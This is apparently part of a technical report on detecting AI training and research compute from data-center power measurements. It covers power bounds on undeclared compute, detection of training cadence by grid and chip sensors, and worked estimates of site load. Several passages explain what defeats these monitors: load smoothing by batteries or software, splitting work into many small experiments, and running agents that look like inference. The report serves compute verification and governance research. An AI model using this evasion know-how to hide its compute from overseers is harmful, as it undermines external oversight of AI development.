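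Power caps can narrow the gap further. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) mentions a computing center that limits its 700-watt H200 chips to 600 watts. Under such a cap, a training job that would have drawn 649 watts has to run at 600 watts or less, the same as the chips generating Olmo 3's rollouts. The cap would not affect a chip already drawing less than that.

Finally, a change in GPU power produces a smaller percentage change in site power, because other equipment also draws power. Going from Olmo 3's pretraining to its rollouts would lower GPU power by about 3 to 8 percent. If GPUs draw 41 percent of site power, as in the earlier GB200 estimate, the site's total would fall by only about 1 to 3 percent, well below the seasonal difference at Google's Storey County campus.

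### Why watts do not fix the amount of computation

Even an exact power reading does not show how much computing a chip did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

P = rF + P₀

P is the chip's power, F is the number of operations it does each second, and r is the energy it uses for each operation. P₀ is the overhead, which is the power the chip would use without doing arithmetic, including current leakage.

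Suppose a chip draws 280 watts, of which 80 are overhead and 200 go to computing. If each operation uses 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the chip does 200 trillion operations a second. If each uses 2 picojoules, it does only 100 trillion while still drawing 280 watts.

The energy per operation comes from the way transistors work. Each time a circuit switches, it has to charge or discharge a small amount of capacitance. The power that goes into switching is αCV²f, where α is the share of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, C is the total capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, then F = Nf, and dividing the power by F gives:

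r = αCV² ÷ N

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much r varies on an A100, an older Nvidia chip:

- The number format matters most. Arithmetic with 32-bit numbers took 13.5 times as much energy per operation as arithmetic with 8-bit integers, because longer numbers need more circuitry.
- The data changed the energy by a factor of up to 1.88. Circuits switch only when a bit changes, so multiplying zeros is cheap.
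- Clock speed matters indirectly. It cancels out of the formula for r, but a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. The researchers could not control the clock on their machine, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 from typical voltages.

Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules across the combinations tested, a factor of about 25. Where the data came from in memory made only a 4 percent difference, but the test involved a lot of arithmetic for each number read. The effect of memory location would probably be larger in decoding.

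Power draw also tracks computing only loosely during decoding, a real workload. *HAWK* (2026) reports that a GPU decoding a batch of 32 requests used only 22 to 35 percent of the capacity of its main arithmetic units, but its power draw did not fall in proportion.

Lowering the clock speed also saves energy in practice. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) reports tests of H100 and GB200 chips at different clock speeds during reinforcement learning. By default, Nvidia's software runs the chips near their top speed even when they are waiting for memory or for other chips. On one set-up with 40 H100s, slower clocks cut the GPU energy per training token by 28.2 percent and slowed training by only 0.4 percent. The savings were 5 to 12 percent when the same chips did both the rollouts and the updates, and so spent less time waiting.

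The power draw of those 40 chips fell by more than a quarter while their output hardly changed, so an observer who saw only the power might wrongly conclude that they were doing less work. An observer could also miss an increase in work if a company used efficiency savings to run more agents on the same electricity. Wang and colleagues found that storing a model's weights in 8-bit numbers cut the energy per token of output by a median of 30 percent, and that 4-bit numbers cut it by a median of 39 percent.

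### How much computing a power meter can rule out

Kimpson and colleagues consider an inspector who uses a chip's power reading to check a company's statement of how much computing it did. They assume that the inspector trusts the meter and has confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared 16-bit format. Their result, β, is the largest amount of undeclared computing that the power reading could not rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period at full speed in the declared format.

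Two limits determine β, and the smaller one applies:

β = the smaller of [h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_min + b] and [(1 − h) × γ]

The first limit comes from energy. Declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, and its energy per operation could be anywhere from r_low to r_high. An undeclared operation uses at least r_min of energy, and b allows for uncertainty about the overhead. The second limit is the time left on the chip, multiplied by γ, the speed of the undeclared format relative to the declared one.

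On the A100, r_low was 1.10 picojoules, r_high was 2.19 and r_min was 0.51, while b comes to about 0.26. The value of γ was 2, because the chip's top speed is twice as high with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers. The two limits meet when h is 0.42, which gives the worst case:

β = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The meter could not rule out undeclared computing equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared-format capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the faster format fits more operations into the same time. It is an upper bound that assumes the worst value for every unknown, and a real chip may not be able to reach all of those values at once. Tests on a second A100 showed an uncertainty of at least 0.41.

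Extra checks and assumptions lower the bound, each adding to the ones before it:

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | Bound (β) |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the meter reading and the declared work and format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on the inspector's own chips | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work costs at least as much energy per operation as two tested language-model layers | 0.071 |
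| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 requires the inspector to also know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues write that there is currently no practical way to check it from outside. The drop also depends on the inspector's chips using nearly the same energy per operation as the company's. The final 0.059 therefore applies to a favourable case, and inspectors could not expect that accuracy today. All the measurements are for single A100s, and the researchers have not extended the bound to a whole data center.

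An outsider who monitors a site without the company's help has less information than any of these inspectors, because there is no declared workload to check and the meter usually measures the combined power of thousands of chips and their cooling.

### Power ranges by workload

The ranges below are for GPUs alone. They come mainly from H100s, so the percentages may not hold for newer chips or other manufacturers' designs.

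| Workload | Share of rated power | Watts per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 10–20% | 70–140 |
| Serving a few requests at a time | 43–60% | 300–420 |
| Serving many requests at a time | 80–86% | 560–600 |
| Pretraining | 89–93% | 620–650 |
| Development of a model, average over all experiments | About 83% | About 580 |
| Reinforcement learning, chips generating rollouts | About 86% | About 600 |
| Reinforcement learning, chips updating the model | 19–31% | 130–220 |
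| Reinforcement learning, average over both groups | 58–70% | 410–490 |

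## Telling training from serving by fast changes in power

A busy site can draw about the same average power whether its chips are training models or serving customers. But the power varies differently from second to second, because chips training one model work in step, while chips serving many customers do not. A fast enough sensor can therefore distinguish a large training run from ordinary serving, at least in simulations. A research loop would be much harder to identify, because it consists mostly of small experiments and inference.

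### Why training power rises and falls

Most large training runs are synchronous. In each iteration, every chip processes its share of a batch of examples and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, so they all start the next iteration with the same weights. They draw a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging results. No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest one has finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

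This rise and fall, called the iteration cadence, repeats roughly once a second, or at about 1 hertz (Hz).

*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) includes a one-minute measurement of a single server during fine-tuning. The server drew about 82 percent of its rated power while it calculated and about 25 percent while its chips synchronised. It spent about 12 percent of the time in the lower state.

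In a large cluster, these swings add up to many megawatts. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), an H100's power draw can swing between about 100 and 700 watts. Losses in the power supplies turn that 600-watt swing into 667 watts at the grid, so 100,000 chips swinging in step could change the load by 66.7 MW. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that some large clusters may drop 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second.

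Vercellino and colleagues found that power fluctuations during fine-tuning grew in proportion to the number of servers. Going from 10 servers to 1,000 would therefore make them 100 times larger. Independent fluctuations would grow only 10 times larger because they partly cancel out.

Training also has slower interruptions because operators regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a fault doesn't destroy days of work. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes power falling steeply while a checkpoint is being saved and rising sharply tens of seconds later.

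Serving has no such common rhythm. The software keeps adding new requests to each batch and removing finished ones, and the bursts of power from new prompts don't coincide across servers, so the total power rises and falls irregularly. Uptime Institute writes that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training.

These differences disappear when power is measured over long intervals. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that in hourly data, a training run looks like a large, fairly steady industrial load.

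### Following a drifting cadence

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to find the cadence in the power of a whole site. A simple search for one fixed frequency works badly, because the cadence of a real run drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every iteration for seconds or hours. The method therefore looks for a frequency that stands out from the rest and changes only slowly:

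1. Take five minutes of power readings and subtract the average, which leaves only the variations.
2. Cut the readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before.
3. Calculate the spectrum of each frame, which is the strength of the variations at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so there are 23 narrow bands, or bins, between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
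4. Compare each bin with the median bin in the same frame. The result is the bin's contrast.
5. Find the path through the 36 frames, with one bin per frame, that has the highest total contrast after a penalty for changing frequency.

The contrast of a bin is a logarithm:

L = ln(strength of the bin ÷ median strength in the frame)

The path score is:

V = (1/36) × the largest possible value of [(L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆) − (d₂ + d₃ + … + d₃₆)]

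Here L₁ is the contrast of the path's bin in the first frame, and so on. The term d₂ is the number of bins the path moves between the first and second frames. The score is the average contrast along the best path, minus a penalty of 1/36 for each bin of movement.

Suppose the cadence is five times as strong as the median in every frame and drifts by one bin nine times in five minutes. The average contrast is ln 5, or about 1.61, and the penalty is 9 ÷ 36 = 0.25, so this path scores 1.36. Irregular power also gets a positive score, because the search can always connect some random peaks into a path. In one example with serving and no large training run, the best path scored 0.73.

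There are too many possible paths to check one by one, but a standard procedure called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without doing so. Engineers already use it to track drifting signals in sonar.

### How well the detector works

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, so that 1 percent of traces without a large training run would cause a false alarm. They then tested 200 traces with a large run at each of several levels of drift. The detector found every run at moderate drift and 96 percent at the greatest drift.

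| Typical drift of the cadence | Line-tracking detector | Fixed-frequency search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | Not stated |

A 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site with no large run would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a method that combines the scores from these periods. It converts each score into a number that should average no more than 1 if there is no large run, multiplies the numbers together, and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the method raised three false alarms.

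These results all come from simulated data. The training traces follow a model based on published measurements, from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Kimpson and colleagues built the serving model themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They deliberately made its fluctuations large, which should make the test harder than it would be at a site with many independent servers.

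The main training run takes 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power, so its cadence dominates the readings, which makes the test easier. The remaining 10 percent goes to four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning runs.

All the simulated runs also have a cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, power swings in practice repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. A run with five-second iterations would have a cadence of 0.2 Hz, below the range the detector searches. Multiples of 0.2 Hz might still show up within the range, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test such runs. They could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames.

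### The meter it needs

In the simulations, the detector needed at least two meter readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less, to identify the cadence.

The effect of averaging depends on how the averaging time τ compares with the length of a cycle. For a smooth cycle of frequency f, the share of the swing that remains is:

share remaining = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

Half-second averages keep about 64 percent of a 1 Hz power swing. One-second averages remove it, because each reading covers a full cycle and the high and low phases cancel. When the meter averaged over one second, the detection rate fell to 32 percent, even with 20 readings a second.

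Taking only one reading a second had almost the same effect, with a detection rate of 33 percent. A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to record a frequency correctly. Two readings a second are therefore only enough for frequencies up to 1 Hz, and faster cadences appear at false, lower frequencies, where the simulated detector could still find them. But many real meters filter out fast variations to prevent such errors, and with a sharp filter the detector would need about 3.4 readings a second.

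### Measurements closer to the chip

A sensor on a single chip gets a much clearer signal than one at the site's connection to the grid. Three studies from 2026 used real measurements from sensors on individual chips to identify what a chip was doing.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 traces of five seconds each, at 10 million readings a second. The traces cover 17 language models, which the researchers both trained and ran, and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier labeled each trace as training, inference or something else, and was right 97 percent of the time, even for models that were not in its training data.

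The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights. The update mostly moves data through memory, so the current briefly drops in a characteristic way. This happens even on a single chip, which has no other chips to wait for. The classifier performed almost as well with only one in every 256 readings, but that is still about 39,000 a second.

Much slower readings can also work if they cover more than power. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements reported by Nvidia's software, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took one reading a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and mislabeled about 3 percent of the non-training cases as training. When they trained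 it on one type of data-center GPU and tested it on another, its accuracy usually stayed above 90 percent. However, the chip's operator controls the software that reports the readings.

Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs none. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a model only to permitted work (inference and idling), so that it flagged anything that differed from that work. During a day of recordings, the model detected all 188 scored episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

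This method depends on a complete record of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the record, the alarm was on for almost all of the time the chip was idle. Leaving idling out of the fitted model but including it when setting the alarm threshold had a worse result, because the threshold became so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

| Study | Sensor | Readings per second | Data | Main result |
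|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for a whole site | 2 or more | Simulated | At least 96% of large runs detected |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nvidia's built-in measurements | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on a GPU's power cables | 10 million | 930 traces from one H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Probe on a GPU's power cables | About 200,000 | 23.4 hours from one H200 | All 188 training episodes detected |

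Deliberate disguise can lower the detection rates of such methods.

### Small experiments and inference

The site-level detector is meant to detect one large training run, but a research loop may consist of many small ones.

The simulated sites without a large run still contained the eight smaller jobs, and Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold with those jobs running. Each used about 1.25 percent of the AI workload's peak power. By design, therefore, the detector does not flag experiments of that size.

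A site full of such experiments would probably not trigger the detector either. If one run takes 90 percent of peak power and its power drops by 30 percent in each iteration, the site's load swings by 27 percent of the peak. If 72 small runs instead split that 90 percent equally and iterate at different paces, their swings would mostly cancel. Each run would take 1.25 percent of the peak, so the typical variation would be about 3 percent (1.25 × 0.3 × √72). That variation would also be spread over many frequencies, leaving no single one for the detector to track.

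Medium-sized runs would be easier to detect. In one test, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run to 20 percent of peak power and divided the rest among the eight other jobs. The detector still raised an alarm every time. Detecting a research loop would therefore depend on whether it ran a few large experiments or hundreds of small ones.

The agents would not produce a regular rhythm in power draw. They run inference, and thousands of them working on different problems would look much like thousands of customers in the power data. Rollouts in reinforcement learning are also inference. The weight updates that follow them are training, but they may involve only a small part of the system. If an update happens once every few minutes, that cycle is also far too slow for the detector to pick up.

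Some inference, however, could cause false alarms. A company that tests a model on a large set of questions may send them through in equal batches, with pauses between them. Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference whose power rose and fell at 0.9 Hz, and their classifiers, which combined the path score with other features of the trace, mistook it for training in at least 97 percent of cases. An alarm is evidence of a regular schedule, and an observer would need other information to decide whether that schedule came from training.

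Sensors on individual chips would be better at finding small experiments, because they can detect training on one chip regardless of what the rest of the site is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe needs to measure current for only five seconds. But an outsider would need physical access to the servers to install such probes, and even then the probes would classify an agent's work as inference.

### Batteries and software that smooth the load

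Large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so data-center owners have strong reasons to remove the swings used for detection.

Meta already uses software to smooth out the power pulses from training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. A small program on each GPU performs meaningless calculations whenever the training job leaves it with little to do. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, enough to fill the gaps between periods of computing. On a training cluster that filled a whole site, it eliminated the pulses and slowed applications by less than 3 percent.

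Batteries or capacitors can also smooth the load by charging when the chips need little power and discharging when they need more. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes capacitors inside servers that absorb the fastest swings and Nvidia firmware that limits how quickly power rises and falls.

Grid companies are starting to demand such measures. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed limits. The American Transmission Company, which operates in the Midwest, would limit oscillations above 0.1 Hz to swings of 25 MW. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, would forbid repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds. The 66.7 MW swing of 100,000 H100s would have to shrink by about 60 percent to meet the first limit and by 85 percent to meet the second.

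The detector might still work if smoothing removes only part of the cadence. In the simulations, a filter that removed half of the swing around one frequency lowered the detection rate by no more than two percentage points. A filter that removed 90 to 100 percent of the swing near the middle of the range lowered the rate to between 45 and 63 percent. Smoothing as thorough as Meta's, or a battery large enough to flatten the load, would leave no cadence for a meter outside the site to measure.

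### Who has fast enough readings

Several organisations measure the power of data centers, but most of their readings are too slow to show a cadence of about 1 Hz.

| Sensor | Typical readings | Fast enough? | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One every 15 minutes to an hour | No | Utility and customer |
| Ordinary grid monitoring (SCADA) | One every 1–5 seconds | No, though it could record a drop of tens of seconds | Utilities and grid operators |
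| Phasor measurement unit (PMU) | 30–120 a second | Yes | Utilities and grid operators |
| Waveform recorder | Thousands a second | Yes, but most save data only after a disturbance | Utilities and grid operators |
| Meta's rack power supplies | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | No | Data-center owner |

PMUs are the most promising of these. They track voltage and current on the high-voltage grid, and transmission companies have installed many of them over the past two decades. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the relevant standard requires PMUs to be accurate for oscillations from 0.1 Hz up to at least 2 Hz at normal reporting rates, which covers the detector's whole range. A PMU at a substation that supplies only one data center could therefore record the site's cadence without any new equipment.

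Dominion Energy, a utility based in Virginia, has come closest to doing this. In July 2025, its engineers noticed the power on a transmission line swinging by 10 to 15 MW about every two and a half seconds. The swings appeared just after another line had failed, so they looked like a sign of an unstable grid. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced them to a 100 MW data center. Its power had been swinging before the failure, which redirected the swings onto a single line.

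The researchers then examined about a year of readings from the site. Its power followed several different rhythms, each lasting at least several days:

- From mid-June to early September 2024, the main frequency was 0.7 Hz. This rhythm did not return during the rest of the period.
- The most common frequency over the whole period was 0.2 Hz. In December 2024 it kept drifting, but in 2025 it was steady.
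- The 0.4 Hz rhythm that alarmed the engineers first appeared almost a year after the site opened.

This is good evidence that a utility can notice when the computing at a site changes. All three frequencies are plausible for training, and two of them are within the detector's range. But Mishra and colleagues could not tell from the readings what the computers were doing or why the rhythm changed. They note that asking customers helps but would not be practical for every site.

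Sources other than AI can also cause oscillations. In October 2024, PMU readings near a cryptocurrency mine in Texas showed a swing of 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz. Chatterjee and colleagues describe how a waveform recorder at the same place showed that the swing was actually 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The PMU reported only 30 readings a second, too few to capture such a fast oscillation. In a presentation about large loads in ERCOT's area, Yazdanpanah (2025) also stressed the need for high-resolution data.

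Slower readings might be enough to detect one training run spread over several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, compare one-second readings from different substations. If all the sites vary by similar amounts and each pair has the same correlation ρ, their index for N substations is:

synchronisation index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

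With three substations, the index is 0.33 if the loads vary independently and 1 if they move exactly together. The index identified synchronised periods in a simulated grid with three AI data centers. The simulation assumes that these periods last 10 to 30 seconds and that power spikes while the chips exchange results. However, the server measurement described earlier shows power dropping during that exchange. The method would also miss a research loop whose experiments ran separately at each site.

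Grid companies may soon know more about what data centers are doing. In May, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, issued an alert titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC asked grid companies to find out what share of each site is for training, inference or other uses, to install recorders that run continuously, and to review a site's effect on the grid when its owner repurposes it for a "significantly different application".

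NERC's example of repurposing is a cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training site. A company that moved chips from serving to large training runs might also have to report the change. If it instead moved chips from serving customers to running its own agents, both uses would count as inference. Grid companies had to report their progress to NERC by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the steps. The public report will protect confidential information.

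Outside researchers have very little data to work with. At a March 2026 webinar of the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative, a group that promotes the use of PMUs, someone asked where to find real power traces of AI training. In the published answers from NASPI (2026), another attendee replied that very few public traces come from data centers rather than test equipment.

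## What a research loop on existing hardware would change

If a company moved a fifth of a large site's chips from serving customers to running its own research agents, the site's load would hardly change. Moving those chips to training could change the load more, but usually by less than the weather does. Using idle chips would change it much more clearly, though an outsider would usually need hourly meter readings to see the difference.

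### A worked site

Take a site with a capacity of 1,000 MW and a PUE of 1.2, so that its IT power at full capacity is 1,000 ÷ 1.2 = 833 MW. Its load at any moment is:

load = PUE × IT power × (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the share of the chips doing one kind of work. The power fraction p₁ is the fraction of their maximum power that those chips and their servers draw while doing it. As a first guess, let the power fraction be 0.25 for idle chips, 0.6 for serving and 0.8 for training. If every chip is serving, the load is 1.2 × 833 × 0.6 = 600 MW.

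At this site, PUE × IT power is always 1,000 MW, so the effect of any move is simple to calculate:

change in load = 1,000 MW × share of chips moved × difference in power fraction

Suppose the company moves 20 percent of the chips from serving users to running research agents. The agents also run inference, so the power fraction stays at 0.6 and the load stays at 600 MW.

If the same chips go to training instead, the power fraction rises by 0.2, so the load rises by 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40 MW, to 640 MW.

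Running research on idle chips would change the load more. Suppose customers keep every chip busy from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., but 20 percent of the chips are idle for the other 11 hours. The load is then 600 MW by day and 530 MW by night. If research agents use the idle chips at night, the night load rises by 70 MW and the daily pattern disappears. The site uses 14,400 MWh a day instead of 13,630, an increase of 5.6 percent, and its load factor rises from 0.95 to 1. Its peak load stays at 600 MW, so a record of monthly peaks like the one ERCOT publishes would not change.

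Finally, the company could add buildings with another 200 MW of capacity, which would draw about 120 MW when serving. Epoch AI uses a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so the expansion would cost about $6 billion. The new buildings would be easy to see from above, but the company would no longer be working with fixed hardware.

### The same site with measured power fractions

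Server measurements suggest that these guesses are too low for a busy site and exaggerate the difference between serving and training. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' four-H100 server drew 80 percent of its rated power when serving many prompts, and the eight-H100 server that Latif and colleagues tested drew 18 percent when idle.

Most of the other measurements cover only GPUs. In a site full of GB200 systems, the GPUs use about 57 percent of the IT power (1 ÷ 1.74). If the rest of the equipment draws steady power while the chips are busy, a 10-percentage-point change in GPU power changes IT power by about 5.7 points. The estimates below start from busy serving, which draws about 83 percent of a GPU's rated power.

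| Work | GPU power, share of rating | Estimated power fraction for all IT equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 10–20% | 0.18 |
| Serving a few requests at a time | About 52% | 0.62 |
| Serving many requests at a time | About 83% | 0.80 |
| Experiments of many sizes | About 83% | 0.80 |
| Reinforcement learning, all chips | About 64% | 0.69 |
| Pretraining | About 91% | 0.85 |

With every chip busy serving customers, the site now draws 800 MW, at the top of the 60 to 80 percent of capacity that data centers typically use. The first guess of 600 MW better fits a service with few customers per chip.

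Moving 20 percent of the chips from busy serving to pretraining would add only about 10 MW, and moving all of them would add only about 50 MW. The true difference could be smaller, since the server Latif and colleagues tested drew slightly less power while fine-tuning a model (78 percent) than the other server did while serving.

Moving 20 percent of the chips to reinforcement learning would reduce the site's power by about 22 MW, because many chips would be waiting for rollouts. A company might therefore see its power use fall even as its research expanded.

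A research loop would probably combine several of these workloads. Suppose half of the moved chips run agents, a quarter run small experiments and a quarter do reinforcement learning. Only the reinforcement learning chips change the load, lowering it by about 5.5 MW, or 0.7 percent.

The result is more sensitive to how fully the company uses its chips. If the agents sent each chip only a few requests at a time, moving 20 percent of the chips to them would lower the load by 36 MW. If the chips had been serving few customers and then went to pretraining, the load would rise by 46 MW, close to the 40 MW in the first calculation.

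Idle chips also make a bigger difference to power draw when the calculation uses measured values. With 20 percent of its chips idle, the site draws 676 MW. Putting them to work adds 124 MW, bringing the total to 800 MW.

| Change | Effect with first guesses | Effect with measured values |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of chips move from serving to agents | 0 | 0, or −36 MW if the agents underuse the chips |
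| 20% move from serving to training | +40 MW | +10 MW for pretraining, −22 MW for reinforcement learning |
| 20% that were idle at night run agents | +70 MW at night | +124 MW at night |
| New buildings add 20% to capacity | +120 MW | +160 MW |

### What a meter or a satellite would show

Weather alone can change the load more than most of these moves do. Suppose the servers draw a steady 500 MW and the PUE is 1.2 in summer but 1.05 in winter. The site then uses 600 MW in summer and 525 MW in winter, a difference of 75 MW with no change in the computing. At the higher IT load of 667 MW in the second calculation, the seasonal difference is 100 MW.

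Moving every chip at this site from busy serving to pretraining would add only 50 MW, less than the 75 MW effect of the weather. Under the first guesses, the company would have to move 37.5 percent of its chips to match that effect.

An observer with an hourly meter could remove much of the weather's effect by comparing hours with similar temperatures. The meter is accurate to about 4 MW at a load of 800 MW, but repairs, customer demand and cooling settings would still make the load vary. If the daily average still varied randomly by 3 percent, or 24 MW, after the temperature correction, the difference between two weekly averages would have an error of about 13 MW (24 × √(2/7)).

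With that error, an increase of 10 MW would not stand out. A fall of 22 MW might, but the observer could easily attribute it to another cause. An increase of 46 MW should be clear, and one of 124 MW would be obvious from the first night. A sudden change would be easier to notice than one spread over several months, which would look like a seasonal trend.

The daily pattern would be the most useful part of the hourly record. If a site that normally uses less power at night stops doing so, its owner has probably found work for idle chips. That work could be research, but the company might instead have gained customers in another time zone or started selling cheap overnight processing. Even if research agents filled the idle hours, power use would still vary somewhat over the day, because cooling takes less power on cooler nights.

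A power meter that samples faster might detect the change to pretraining if the reassigned chips all trained one model in sync. It would not detect a shift to agents or hundreds of small experiments this way, and batteries or smoothing software could hide even the large training run.

Satellite images would reveal much less. Typical capacity estimates can be off by up to a factor of 1.4, so an outsider might put this site anywhere between about 710 and 1,400 MW, and the move would not change the estimate.

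Thermal images depend on load, but only weakly. If the cooling equipment is 15 °C warmer than the air at a load of 800 MW, an extra 10 MW would warm it by at most about 0.2 °C. The overnight increase of 124 MW would warm it by up to 2.3 °C, or less if the fans sped up. A slightly warmer night would have about the same effect. A high-resolution thermal camera would detect the change more easily if the idle chips had filled whole halls.

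By contrast, an analyst can notice new buildings without an accurate power estimate. An estimate of their 200 MW could be wrong by tens of megawatts, but the cleared land, roofs and cooling units would still be visible.

### How AI companies divide their computing

The site in the worked example starts with every chip serving customers, but the leading companies already use much of their computing for research. This limits how much they could gain by moving more chips to research.

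OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented early example. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on compute for research and development ($3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research) and $1.8 billion on inference. The underlying numbers come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The numbers probably leave out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

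| Company and period | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Under a third |

The 2025 figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The 2026 figure comes from Anthropic's IPO filing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

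These are all shares of spending, and the shares of chips or electricity could differ somewhat. Still, OpenAI seems to have increased the share it gives to serving while Anthropic reduced its own. Outsiders learned this from financial documents and leaks to the press.

With the measured power fractions, such a change would hardly affect the site's load. The example site would draw 800 MW whether half its chips were serving customers and half were running experiments, or a third were serving and two-thirds were running experiments.

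The split also limits how much research computing a company could gain without new hardware. If half of OpenAI's chips were serving customers, moving all of them to research would double the chips available for it. If less than a third of Anthropic's chips were serving customers and all the rest were already doing R&D, moving them would increase its research computing by less than half.

Customers would notice a large shift of chips from serving to research before it reached that limit. Moving 20 percent of a company's chips would remove 40 percent of its serving capacity if it used half its chips for serving, and 60 percent if it used a third. Users might then see slower replies, tighter usage limits or higher prices, which would be easier to detect than a small change in power draw.

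More efficient software would let a company move a smaller share of its chips to research without affecting customers. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped cut the cost of serving by 20 percent, and that further improvements raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15 percent. If a site could produce 15 percent more output from the same chips, it could serve the same customers with about 87 percent of those chips (100 ÷ 1.15). The other 13 percent or so could go to research while the service and the site's power draw stayed about the same.

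The same company's first custom inference chip, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak as the commercial systems in its tests. Replacing old chips with these would change the hardware but would not require a new building or more power.

### How much power research agents use now

OpenAI has published enough about its researchers' use of agents for a rough estimate. In November, it reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Use had already been growing quickly. According to OpenAI, its research department's median use of its Codex agent, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

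Turning dollars into megawatts takes several assumptions:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI use per researcher | OpenAI's median, at list prices | $2,400 a day |
| Cost of the computing | Half the list price | $1,200 a day |
| Number of chips | $2 per H100-hour, running all day | 25 H100s |
| Power per researcher | 1.17 kW per H100, including servers and cooling | 29 kW |
| Power for all researchers | 1,000 researchers, each using the median amount | 29 MW |

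The assumption about list prices follows Epoch AI's judgement that a 50 percent margin on inference was plausible for OpenAI in 2024. The $2 price is the general industry rate Epoch AI used for the same year. The power per chip is the H100's 700 watts, multiplied by 1.74 for the rest of the IT equipment, by 1.2 for PUE and by 0.8 because busy servers draw about 80 percent of their rating. The number of researchers is a round figure chosen for convenience, and the result scales with it. With 3,000 researchers, the estimate would be 88 MW.

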